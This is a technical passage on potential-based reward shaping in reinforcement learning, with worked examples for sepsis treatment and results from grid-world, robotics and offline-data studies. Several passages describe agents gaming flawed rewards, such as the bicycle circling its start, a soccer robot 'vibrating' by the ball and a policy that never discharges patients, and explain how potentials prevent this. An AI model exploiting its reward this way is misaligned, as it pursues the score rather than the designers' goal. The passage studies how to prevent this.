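The best-known failure of shaping involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a program to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the program earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

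Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every ordinary move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives -1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and enough round trips add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

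With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now earns -4. Going forward and back therefore earns -2 in total, the same as without a bonus. Parr gives a similar case from robot soccer, in which a robot rewarded for getting to the ball "vibrates" next to it, touching it repeatedly and never trying to score. A potential for having the ball would also remove the gain from doing this, since the robot would lose the bonus each time it lost the ball.

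With discounting, individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common statement that loops earn nothing. The theorem implies that these rewards give a policy no advantage over others, because every policy's shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total in the end.

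### A patient who never goes home

The earlier bonus for normal blood pressure caused harm without a loop, by rewarding the agent for keeping recovered patients in intensive care. Potentials remove that incentive too, as an example with discounting shows. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, that discharging a stable patient earns a reward of 10 and ends the course of treatment, and that keeping the patient earns nothing. The designer adds a bonus of 2 for every further step the patient spends stable. Keeping the patient forever is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. This is more than the 10 for discharge, so the best policy never discharges anyone.

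Suppose we replace the bonus with a potential of 2 for a stable patient and 0 after discharge. Each step of waiting then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so waiting forever gives a discounted total of −2. Discharge gives 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8.

| When the patient goes home | Base reward only | Bonus of 2 per stable step | Potential of 2 for "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 10 | 8 |
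| After 1 step | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| After 5 steps | 5.9 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Never | 0 | 20 | −2 |

The potential lowers every entry in the base column by 2, so the gap of 10 between going home at once and never going home remains. The bonus reverses the order of the entries.

The potential still gives early feedback. If an unstable patient has a potential of 0, the step that brings the patient to stability immediately adds 1.8 to the reward, so the program can learn that the step was good before the patient is discharged. A relapse subtracts 2. If it happens one step later, discounting reduces that penalty to 1.8 as measured at the time of the improvement, and the two cancel.

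A small enough bonus would also have been safe, because staying for ever is worth less than 10 if the bonus is below 1 point per step. But this limit depends on the discount factor, and falls to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who tuned the bonus at one discount factor and later changed the factor could create the problem without changing the reward.

The bonus can stay at its full size if the program also receives 20 points at discharge. A potential of −20 for "stable" gives the same flat 2 points per step, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, but it also gives 20 points on the last step, when the potential rises from −20 to 0. Discharge is then worth 30 against 20 for staying, and the gap is 10 again. Without the final 20 points, the per-step bonus does harm here because the policy determines when the bonus stops.

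### The potential at the end of treatment

The original theorem dealt mainly with courses of treatment that never end, but hospital stays do end. The leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ can then change which treatment is best, because the treatment affects the patient's final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1000. With a starting potential of 0, the shaped return is $100 + 10\gamma$ for the first ending and $1000\gamma$ for the second. The second is therefore higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

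His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a course stops, so that the last step removes whatever credit the program has built up. This is why the reward for discharge was 8 rather than 10 in the example above. Setting the shaping reward of the final step to zero, as he had earlier proposed, doesn't work, because the same difference in potentials could occur one step before the end. A state that ends one patient's course can keep its usual potential in another patient's course if that patient continues from there.

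The final potential is easy to get wrong in sepsis. Suppose the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, there is no discounting, and the potential is the negative of the SOFA score. If the designer leaves the potential from the last recorded measurements in place at the end of an episode, a survivor who leaves with a SOFA score of 6 and a patient who dies with a last recorded score of 4 both get −5 (1 − 6 and −1 − 4), apart from the starting potential. Setting the final potential to zero puts the survivor ahead by 2 again.

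Grześ also points out that stopping every course after a fixed number of steps creates many different end states. The sepsis studies do this when they cut records off at 72 or 80 hours. If a program learns its potential from data, nothing guarantees that the learned value at the end will be zero, and Bahrpeyma advises imposing it explicitly. (Klassen's bicycle could keep a potential of 9 at the goal because there was only one goal, so every finished ride had the same leftover.)

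### Testing the sepsis rewards

The common clinical formulas can now be checked term by term. Many of them reward improvement with a plain difference, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and leave out the discount factor. Parr mentions that people sometimes do this in practice. Without discounting it is correct. Otherwise, the plain difference equals the safe form plus an extra reward:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

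The extra term rewards the program at every step for being in a state with a high potential. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 2 for "stable", the program gains 2 when a patient stabilises and loses 2 if the patient relapses one step later. That loss is discounted to 1.8 at the time of the improvement, so the round trip yields a net gain of 0.2. In the discharge example, waiting now gives a reward of 0 and discharge gives 8, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8 and the patient still goes home. With a potential of 12, though, discharge gives −2 and waiting gives 0, so the patient stays forever. The safe form with the same potential gives −2 for discharge and −12 for staying forever, so discharge is still the better choice.

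The SOFA term in the reward of Raghu and colleagues, $-0.125\,(\text{SOFA}' - \text{SOFA})$, is a plain difference. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its extra term is −0.0125 per step for a patient with a score of 10. Over 18 steps this comes to about −0.2, against ±15 for survival or death, so this part of the reward comes close to the safe form. The other two terms are further from it:

- The lactate term applies tanh to the change. A potential would have to charge the same for one rise of 4 as for four rises of 1, but tanh charges much less for the single rise. This is the source of the lactate loophole described earlier.
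- The term for an unchanged SOFA score penalises a patient who stays at 10 at every step, while a patient who swings between 9 and 10 escapes it. No function of the state alone can produce this pattern as a difference.

The lactate term seems the most serious of the three because its constant is also the largest. A simple repair would be to remove the tanh, multiply the next state's value by $\gamma$, and set the potential to zero at the end.

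Some designers penalise the level of the SOFA score with a term such as $-c \times \text{SOFA}'$, which is not potential-based. It depends only on the next state, so $\Phi(s)$ would have to be the same for every $s$, and the shaping term would then be the same at every step, whatever the SOFA score. With $c = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and ±15 for the outcome, a patient who spends 18 steps at a score of 10 and then survives has a return of about −20, which is worse than the −15 for dying at once. The penalty stops at death, so the program can get a higher return when a patient with a long illness dies early. If the designer uses $-0.2 \times \text{SOFA}$ as a potential instead, both patients' returns rise by the same 2 points and survival still has the higher return.

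Riachi and colleagues also find that the log-odds reward of Peng and colleagues does not have the safe form, because it is an undiscounted difference, with the log-odds of death as a negative potential. They add that the predicted risk depends on how the doctors in the records treated their patients, so it may be wrong for a new policy. This would be harmless if the risk served only as a shaping potential, since any function of the state will do, but here it is the whole reward. If Peng and colleagues had used the discounted form and set the final potential to zero, every policy would have scored the same for a given patient, leaving the program nothing to learn. The log-odds reward is therefore better described as a different goal than as a faulty shaping term. To turn it into shaping, a designer would restore survival as the base reward and use the log-odds only as the potential.

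Shaping terms that keep the best policy can still look odd when a clinician reads them one at a time. Suppose the potential is the negative of the SOFA score and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a patient stays at a score of 10, the shaping term is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step, even though the patient has not improved. If the score improves to 8, the term is 2.8. If the patient dies, the potential jumps from −10 to 0 and the term is 10. Any doctor would object to that number, but the shaping terms add up to the same discounted total of 10 for every course that starts at a score of 10, so only the base reward affects which course is better. Having clinicians review individual rewards is a strength of hand-written rewards, but it works less well here. It makes more sense to show clinicians the potential itself and ask whether it ranks patients sensibly.

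### Potentials for doses and potentials that change

A potential that depends only on the patient's state can't express advice such as "avoid the maximum vasopressor dose in patients with mild illness". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain, the shaping term becomes

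$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The optimal Q-values now fall by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between doses, so the dose with the highest shaped Q-value may not be the best one. Suppose that dose A has an original Q-value of 10 and dose B has 8, and the advice gives A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are 5 and 8, so the program would choose B even though A is better and the advice favored it. To avoid this, the program has to add the potential back before choosing, which restores the values to 10 and 8. A hospital that deploys the policy therefore needs the potential as well as the learned Q-values to choose the right doses.

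Potentials may also change during training, for example because the designer keeps updating a mortality predictor. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the shaping term is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

with each potential taken at the moment when the patient is in the state. The program then arrives in a state and leaves it under the same version of the potential, and the two terms cancel as before. If someone updates a state's potential from 2 to 5 in between, the arrival pays 2 (before discounting), the departure costs 5, and the sum no longer works out.

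This matters for learning from patient records, because the algorithm goes through the same stored steps many times. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling an updated potential. If a program keeps the old value for the state a step leaves and computes a new one for the state it enters, the proof no longer holds. If it recomputes both with the current version, the shaping is ordinary potential-based shaping at that moment, but the reward being fitted changes with every update. For a sepsis study, it is probably easiest to finish the potential before training starts and keep it unchanged.

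In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to learn a changing, action-dependent potential from any advice. Their proof seemed to show that the correction needed when choosing an action depends only on the potential's starting value, so a program that started the potential at zero could skip the correction. Years later, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found that the proof was wrong and that bad advice could lead the program to a worse policy. The original experiments had missed this failure because they used only helpful advice, such as advice to move right or down when the program had to cross a grid to the bottom right corner. A corrected version kept the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Behboudian's team proposed an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged, biases the choice of actions towards the advice at first, and lets the bias fade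 to zero.

Some safe bonuses don't start from a potential. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues, in which the designer may add any bonus as long as all of it is subtracted before the course ends. The amount subtracted grows with the delay to make up for discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 2 requires a deduction of about 3.4 five steps later. The discharge example also fits, since the credit for stability is subtracted when the patient leaves.

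### The base reward keeps its mistakes

In all these results, shaping keeps the goal exactly as the designer wrote it in the base reward. If the base reward is survival at 90 days, the best policy after shaping still maximizes survival without regard to disability, even for a patient who has chosen comfort care. A potential carefully built by experts would not help that patient, because the theorem guarantees that their knowledge can't change the goal. Shaping also preserves the designer's choice of discount factor. A designer who believes that organ failure matters in itself, and not just as a sign of danger, should put it in the base reward and accept that it will change the best policy.

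The guarantee also preserves errors that come from the data, because it holds for any transitions, including badly estimated ones. If a team added a potential-based term to the AI Clinician's reward, with the potential set to zero at the end of each course, and solved the same estimated problem exactly, the recommendation based on six survivors would not change. Shaping alone would also not fix the undertreatment of the sickest patients, to the extent that gaps in the records cause it.

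Researchers should also score the finished policy on the base reward alone. In theory, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, but weighted importance sampling does not keep the change equal across policies. Suppose the two invented patients from the section on policy evaluation, with weights of 3.6 and 0.4 under the new policy, have starting potentials of 5 and 1. Shaping lowers the doctors' average by 3 and the new policy's estimate by 4.6, so the new policy's estimated advantage drops from 80 to 78.4 although neither policy has changed.

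## When shaping speeds up learning and when it does not

The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees that the added reward does not change which policies are optimal, but it does not limit how long a program takes to find one. With a poor potential, learning can take longer than with no shaping at all.

Learning would be easiest if the potential were the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy. Shaping lowers every Q-value by the potential, so the best dose in each state would then have a Q-value of 0 and all the others would be negative. Doses with Q-values of 40, 42 and 35 become −2, 0 and −7. These numbers are also the expected shaped rewards for a single step:

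$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

A program could therefore judge a dose by what happens in the next four hours instead of waiting for the end of the stay. But anyone who knew $V^*$ would already have solved the problem, so designers have to guess it.

### The 1999 grid world

Ng and colleagues tested such a guess in their original paper. As Klassen describes it, a program had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move towards the goal gains about 0.8 cells on average, so reaching a goal $d$ cells away should take about $d/0.8$ steps. The team used $\Phi_0 = -d/0.8$ as the potential and also tried half that value.

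With the full-strength potential, an attempt to move towards the goal earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2. With the half-strength potential, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5. Without shaping, both are −1, so the program has no basis for preferring either direction until information has spread back from the goal. Both potentials sped up learning, even though the half-strength one is far from $V^*$.

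### Shaping as a different starting point

In 2003 Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as raising the starting Q-values by $\Phi$. After each step, Q-learning moves one Q-value by a fraction $\alpha$ of its error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose program A receives shaping rewards and starts from some table of Q-values. Program B receives no shaping and starts from the same table with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Both go through the same steps. As long as B's values exceed A's by exactly $\Phi$, B's error is

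$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_A(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - Q_A(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Taking $\Phi(s')$ out of the max gives $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_A(s',a') - Q_A(s,a)$, which is A's error with the shaping reward included. The two tables therefore change by the same amount, and they still differ by $\Phi$ after the update. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, the base reward is 0 and the potential rises from 2 to 5. A starts at 0 and B starts at 2. Both have an error of 2.5, so A moves to 1.25 and B moves to 3.25.

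Within a state, the gap is the same for every action. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between Q-values, so A and B also behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who keeps Q-values in a table should initialize the table with the potential instead of shaping the reward. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous, because starting a neural network at a chosen function is harder than filling in a table.

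The proof also shows how a potential can do harm. Wiewiora warns that if the starting Q-values are too low, a program may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time is only polynomial. Suppose the only reward is 1 at the goal and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If every Q-value starts at −1, the Q-value of the first action tried moves towards 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. That action now looks better than the untried ones, even if it only led into a wall, so the program keeps choosing it. If every Q-value starts at 1, the Q-value of a tried action drops towards 0.95, so the program tries the others.

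Even a perfect potential can fail if the initial Q-values don't suit it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the optimal value function, $V^*$, as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With Q-values starting at −1 or 1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With Q-values starting at 0, it learned quickly, but its performance stayed unstable for a long time. An offset of 0.01 removed the instability.

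### How much searching a guess can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculated how much a rough guess at $V^*$ can speed up learning. They started from an algorithm that adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that it explores everything at least a little. They gave it a guess $\tilde V$ and a factor $\beta$ such that $V^*$ never exceeds $\beta \tilde V$. Their version makes the bonus proportional to $\tilde V$ and caps every estimated value at $\beta \tilde V$.

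The cap lets the algorithm give up on whole regions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 42, and another action leads to a state with a guessed value of 20. If $\beta$ is 1.5, that state is worth at most 30, so a few tries are enough to drop the action. The algorithm also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through dropped actions. Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as *regret*, the total return lost compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, their bound is

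$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\;|A|\;T}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per attempt, $T$ the number of attempts, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|S_{\text{left}}|$ the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. Without the guess, all the states would count, and $H^2$ would replace $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$.

The guess speeds up learning more when it can rule out more of the maze. In simulations, it helped most when the program started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left, because the program could ignore the right half. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was nowhere else to go. Guesses with $\beta$ of 1.2 and 1.5 did about equally well, while much looser ones slowed learning. However, the team made these guesses by distorting the known $V^*$, which a hospital would not have. The method also uses the guess inside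 the algorithm instead of adding the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so the result supports shaping only in the loose sense.

### A running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), tested the strict form on a harder problem. A simulated humanoid robot had to learn to run at a commanded speed by controlling ten leg joints. One version had only the base reward. The others added terms for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and regular joint positions, either as direct rewards at every step or as potentials. The team trained each version ten times.

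The potentials sped up learning only marginally but made it more consistent. The variance of the final base reward across the ten runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with neither. The team then varied the weight of each extra term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Results with potentials changed little, while large direct rewards led the robot to favor posture over running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, since a running robot has to lean.

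This is a good argument for potentials in medicine, where researchers can't watch a policy fail and then adjust the weights. However, the team found learning unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there. They gave up the strict guarantee by doing so, although the potentials still influenced the final policy less than direct rewards did.

### Walls and lava

Shaping by distance worked well in the 1999 grid, which had no obstacles. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested grids with obstacles. The program had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only opening in a line of wall or lava. It could observe only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around itself, and stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around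 the obstacles. Each version had ten runs of three million steps, and the team registered the main comparisons in advance. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning means a higher number.

| Task | View | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
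| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the unshaped program mostly failed because it never found the opening, and the shortest-path potential led it there. The straight-line potential pulled it towards the goal through the lava and didn't help. In the wall task, the unshaped program already did well, so there was little for shaping to improve. With the small view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning. Three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned at all, though the average loss for that potential was not statistically significant. A bonus that rewarded getting closer but did not penalize moving away failed in all 20 runs.

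A potential based on SOFA, a score of organ dysfunction, may mislead the agent in the same way as the straight-line distance. If an operation to drain an infection makes organ function worse for a day before it improves, the shaping reward can discourage the treatment the patient needs.

Shaping also increased deaths. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava without shaping and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The potentials were negative and had to become zero at the end of an attempt, so the last step always earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Every completed attempt had the same discounted total from shaping, so the best policy still avoided lava, but the program learned this only after dying many times.

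### Adding a constant to the potential

If a designer adds a constant $c$ to every potential except the final zero, the reward for an ordinary step falls by $(1-\gamma)c$ and the reward for the last step falls by $c$. Every completed course loses the same discounted total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The individual rewards can look completely different, though. Here they are for a patient with a SOFA score of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$:

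| What happens next | Potential of −SOFA | Potential of 24 − SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Score improves to 9 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Score stays at 10 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Score worsens to 11 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Stay ends, by discharge or death | +10 | −14 |

One potential rewards a deterioration and the other penalises an improvement. Müller and Kudenko show that with discounting, any continuous potential gives some small changes the wrong sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both potentials give one-point changes at this score the right sign.

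Shaping with a potential does not affect a program that has finished learning, but a program that is still learning reacts to the rewards it has seen so far. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, a common algorithm that learns from short stretches of experience and rescales the rewards. Their shortest-path potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal, the program earned 0.005 for each step it stood still. Adding 1 to the potential turns this reward into a penalty of 0.005, but it also lowers the reward for the step that reaches the goal by almost 1.

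The three runs that never learned went in circles until time ran out, and the cause is still unknown. The per-step bonus seemed the likely cause because circling earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal (about 2.5 to 2.8 points against 2.1). But when the team added 1 to the potential, two of ten new runs still never learned, and the program went in circles about as often as before. Halfway through the first million steps, five runs were succeeding less than 5% of the time, compared with three before the change, though with so few runs this difference could be chance.

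Müller and Kudenko found a much clearer effect in their own tests. In a grid where only the goal earned a reward, they tried three starting Q-values and several constants. For each starting value, only the constant predicted by their formula produced the best policy within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a constant that cancelled the penalty of 1 per step gave the best results.

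### What is left for fixed hospital records

In all these experiments, much of the benefit came from trying better actions sooner, but a program that learns from hospital records can't try actions. Suppose it keeps its Q-values in a table and compares only doses that doctors gave in each state, as a method by Fujimoto and colleagues does. The records determine the estimated transitions and rewards, and with $\gamma$ below 1, these determine a single set of correct Q-values. Shaping lowers the values of all recorded doses in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$. Once training has converged, the program therefore chooses the same dose in each state as it would without shaping, however good or bad the potential is.

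If the program can also choose doses that doctors never gave, shaping can change its choice. No record updates the Q-value of such a dose, so it stays at its starting value. Suppose two recorded doses are worth 40 and 42 without shaping, and an unrecorded one starts at 0. With a potential of 30, the recorded doses end up at 10 and 12, and the program still picks the second. With a potential of 50, they end up at −10 and −8, and the program picks the untried dose. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting the untried dose at 50 without shaping, so the new choice rests on an assumed value rather than data about what the dose would do.

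Shaping can still help when learning is only approximate:

- **Neural networks.** Suppose the best two doses are worth 80 and 82 for one patient and 10 and 12 for a sicker one. With potentials of 80 and 10, they become 0 and 2 for both patients. The network can then concentrate on the difference between doses instead of the much larger difference between patients. This works only if the network can fit what remains. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspect that in their failed runs it could not, because the potential depended on things outside the program's view.
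- **Early stopping.** Q-learning may pass an outcome back only one step per sweep through the records. After five sweeps, a decision made ten steps before the end still reflects nothing about survival. With shaping, it already reflects the potential of the states up to five steps later. If training stops there, however, the policy also contains the potential's mistakes.
- **Noisy short-term estimates.** Some algorithms add up the rewards over a few steps. With a reward only for survival, most such sums are zero, whereas the shaping terms show whether the patient improved. In plain Q-learning from a table the noise stays the same, because Wiewiora's two programs make identical errors.

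Adding a positive constant to every reward can also make a network less likely to choose doses missing from the records. The constant raises the correct Q-values, but the network's outputs for actions missing from the data tend to stay near their starting values, close to zero, so those actions look worse by comparison. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested this on fixed data from simulated robots. The positive constant improved two established offline algorithms, and a negative constant made them worse.

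In hospital data, adding a constant to the reward at every step would favor long stays, as the bonus for stable patients did, and the same remedy works. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one extra point per step, adding 100 points instead of 1 on the last step gives every patient the same discounted total of added points. It is uncertain how much this would help with real records, because a network's estimates for unfamiliar doses don't reliably stay near zero.

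Bahrpeyma recommends that researchers using shaping on fixed data distinguish its effect from that of any rule that keeps the policy close to the data.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Such rules can matter more than the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies on fixed data from simulated robots. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many datasets, policies trained on these replacements still performed well. For a hopping robot, they often outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

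Li and colleagues attribute the result to both the algorithm and the data. Many offline algorithms assign low values to anything the data do not cover. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so the data do not show what happens after a fall, and these algorithms avoid falling whatever the reward is. Long recordings also tend to show good hopping, because a robot that hops well stays up.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked this pattern. In recordings of a running robot that all lasted 1,000 steps, programs trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm on data from a mixture of good and bad policies, because a program could stay within that data and still behave badly.

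Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where qualified people make the recorded decisions. If doctors' choices were all nearly optimal, any policy that kept to them would be too, and the reward would hardly matter. But a new policy could then improve little on what doctors already do. Sepsis studies assume that the records contain better and worse choices among 25 doses, so the reward has to distinguish between them.

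The length of a stay is not a reliable guide either, since a short stay can mean a quick recovery or an early death. If researchers code survival as a state that continues forever and let the data stop at death, a cautious program will avoid death even with a reward of zero, because the coding itself distinguishes the two endings. Coding both endings as the same kind of final state removes that distinction.

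Caution would probably help with two problems that shaping does not fix. The first is that the AI Clinician favors a treatment that only six patients had received, all of whom survived. Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with an algorithm that subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from an action with $n$ examples. With an invented penalty of $60/\sqrt{n}$, the average reward falls from 100 to about 76 for the six patients and from 84 to 79 for the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, so the usual treatment scores higher. The second problem is undertreatment of the sickest patients. A policy that stays close to the records has to treat them as aggressively as doctors did.

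In both cases the improvement comes from relying on the doctors' decisions, including the wrong ones. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can reproduce social biases in the data, and that changing the rewards may not remove those biases. If doctors undertreated some group of patients, a cautious program may undertreat that group too.

They also suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check. If a sepsis policy trained on a reversed SOFA reward scored about as well on estimated survival as one trained on the intended reward, the intended reward would explain little of the score. This check would take only a few extra training runs, although small effective samples in sepsis data could hide a real difference.

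## Building the potential function automatically

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy with any potential, but a designer still has to supply one. They can write it by hand, as with the negative SOFA score, or compute it from patient records, written requirements or a language model's judgements.

Bahrpeyma sorts such methods by what they do to the base reward, what makes the shaping term change during training, where its information comes from, and how strong its guarantee is. Only methods that add a term to the base reward can rely directly on the shaping theorem. The guarantees have five grades:

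1. The best policy provably stays the same.
2. Learning provably arrives at the original best policy in the end, for example because the shaping fades out.
3. Some weaker result holds, such as a policy that is close to the best.
4. The method checks its shaping against the base reward during training, but nobody has proved that this is enough.
5. There is neither a proof nor a check.

A grade applies to the formula, not to a particular program that uses it with a neural network. Grades can also change, as when Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning any advice into a potential dropped from the top grade to the bottom one after an error was found in its proof.

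### Values estimated from past data

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, so the obvious approach is to estimate it from recorded states, doses and outcomes, which requires no expert scoring. The researcher estimates what follows each dose in each state, solves the Bellman equation with those estimates, and uses the value of the best dose in each state as that state's potential.

Some programs compute the potential while they learn. Bahrpeyma describes a 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko that derives it from a simplified version of the problem with fewer states, and a 2025 method by Adamczyk and colleagues that uses the program's own current value estimates. Both get the top grade. With fixed hospital records, though, such a potential contains nothing that the program could not learn in its Q-values from the same data, so at best it saves some training time.

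A more serious weakness is *hidden confounding*, where something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look much worse at the bedside, so doctors treat them more aggressively.

| Bedside impression (not recorded) | High dose: patients | High dose: survivors | Low dose: patients | Low dose: survivors |
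|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 90 | 54 | 10 | 3 |
| Better | 10 | 9 | 90 | 63 |
| All, as in the records | 100 | 63 | 100 | 66 |

The high dose is better for both groups. It saves 60% of the worse patients instead of 30%, and 90% of the others instead of 70%. If all 200 patients received it, 150 (75%) would survive, compared with 50% if all received the low dose. But the records show 63% survival with the high dose and 66% with the low one, because most patients who got the high dose were in worse condition to begin with.

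The potential is also wrong, because an ordinary estimate gives this state a value of 66% instead of 75%. If a neighbouring state has a true value of 70% and its estimate from the records happens to be correct, shaping rewards the program for moving patients there, although they would be worse off.

### Causal upper bounds

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, compute an upper bound on the value instead of estimating it exactly. In the example, 63 of the 100 patients on the high dose survived. How many of the other 100 would have survived on that dose is unknown, but it can't be more than 100, so if everyone had received it, at most 163 out of 200 would have survived, or 81.5%. The same argument gives at most 166 out of 200 for the low dose, or 83%. The larger figure is the upper bound for the state, and it is above the true value of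 75%.

For a course of several steps, the calculation works backwards from the end:

$$\bar V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ P(a \mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,\bar V_{h+1}(s')\big) + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\big(b + \max_{s''} \bar V_{h+1}(s'')\big) \Big]$$

Here $\bar V_h(s)$ is the ceiling for state $s$ at step $h$, $P(a \mid s)$ is the share of recorded patients in that state who received dose $a$, $\tilde R$ is their average reward, and $b$ is the highest reward possible in one step. The first part uses what happened to the patients who received the dose. The second part assumes the best possible reward and the best possible next state for everyone else. If there are several sets of records, the method computes a ceiling from each and uses the lowest.

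An upper bound is also a better potential than an estimate that might be too low. Wiewiora showed that a potential acts like initial Q-values, and these do less harm when they are too high than when they are too low.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps. When it is unstable, the right step size depends on something only the robots that generated the data could sense. The true value at the start is 5.5 if the robot is stable and 5.0 if it isn't. Data from a skilled robot give 10 for both, so a potential based on them would not encourage stability. Data from a clumsy robot give about −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, which would discourage it. The ceilings computed from both sets together are 9.5 and 9.0, which are far too high but in the right order. (An appendix lists 9.3 and 7.6, also in the right order.)

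The team also proved a limit on regret, the return lost while learning. As in Gupta and colleagues' method, the potential sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions and caps the value estimates, but here the program also receives the shaping term. Leaving out constants, the limit is

$$\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{ruled out}} \frac{H^5 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,a)} \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\ \text{not ruled out}} \frac{H^6 \log(SAT)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

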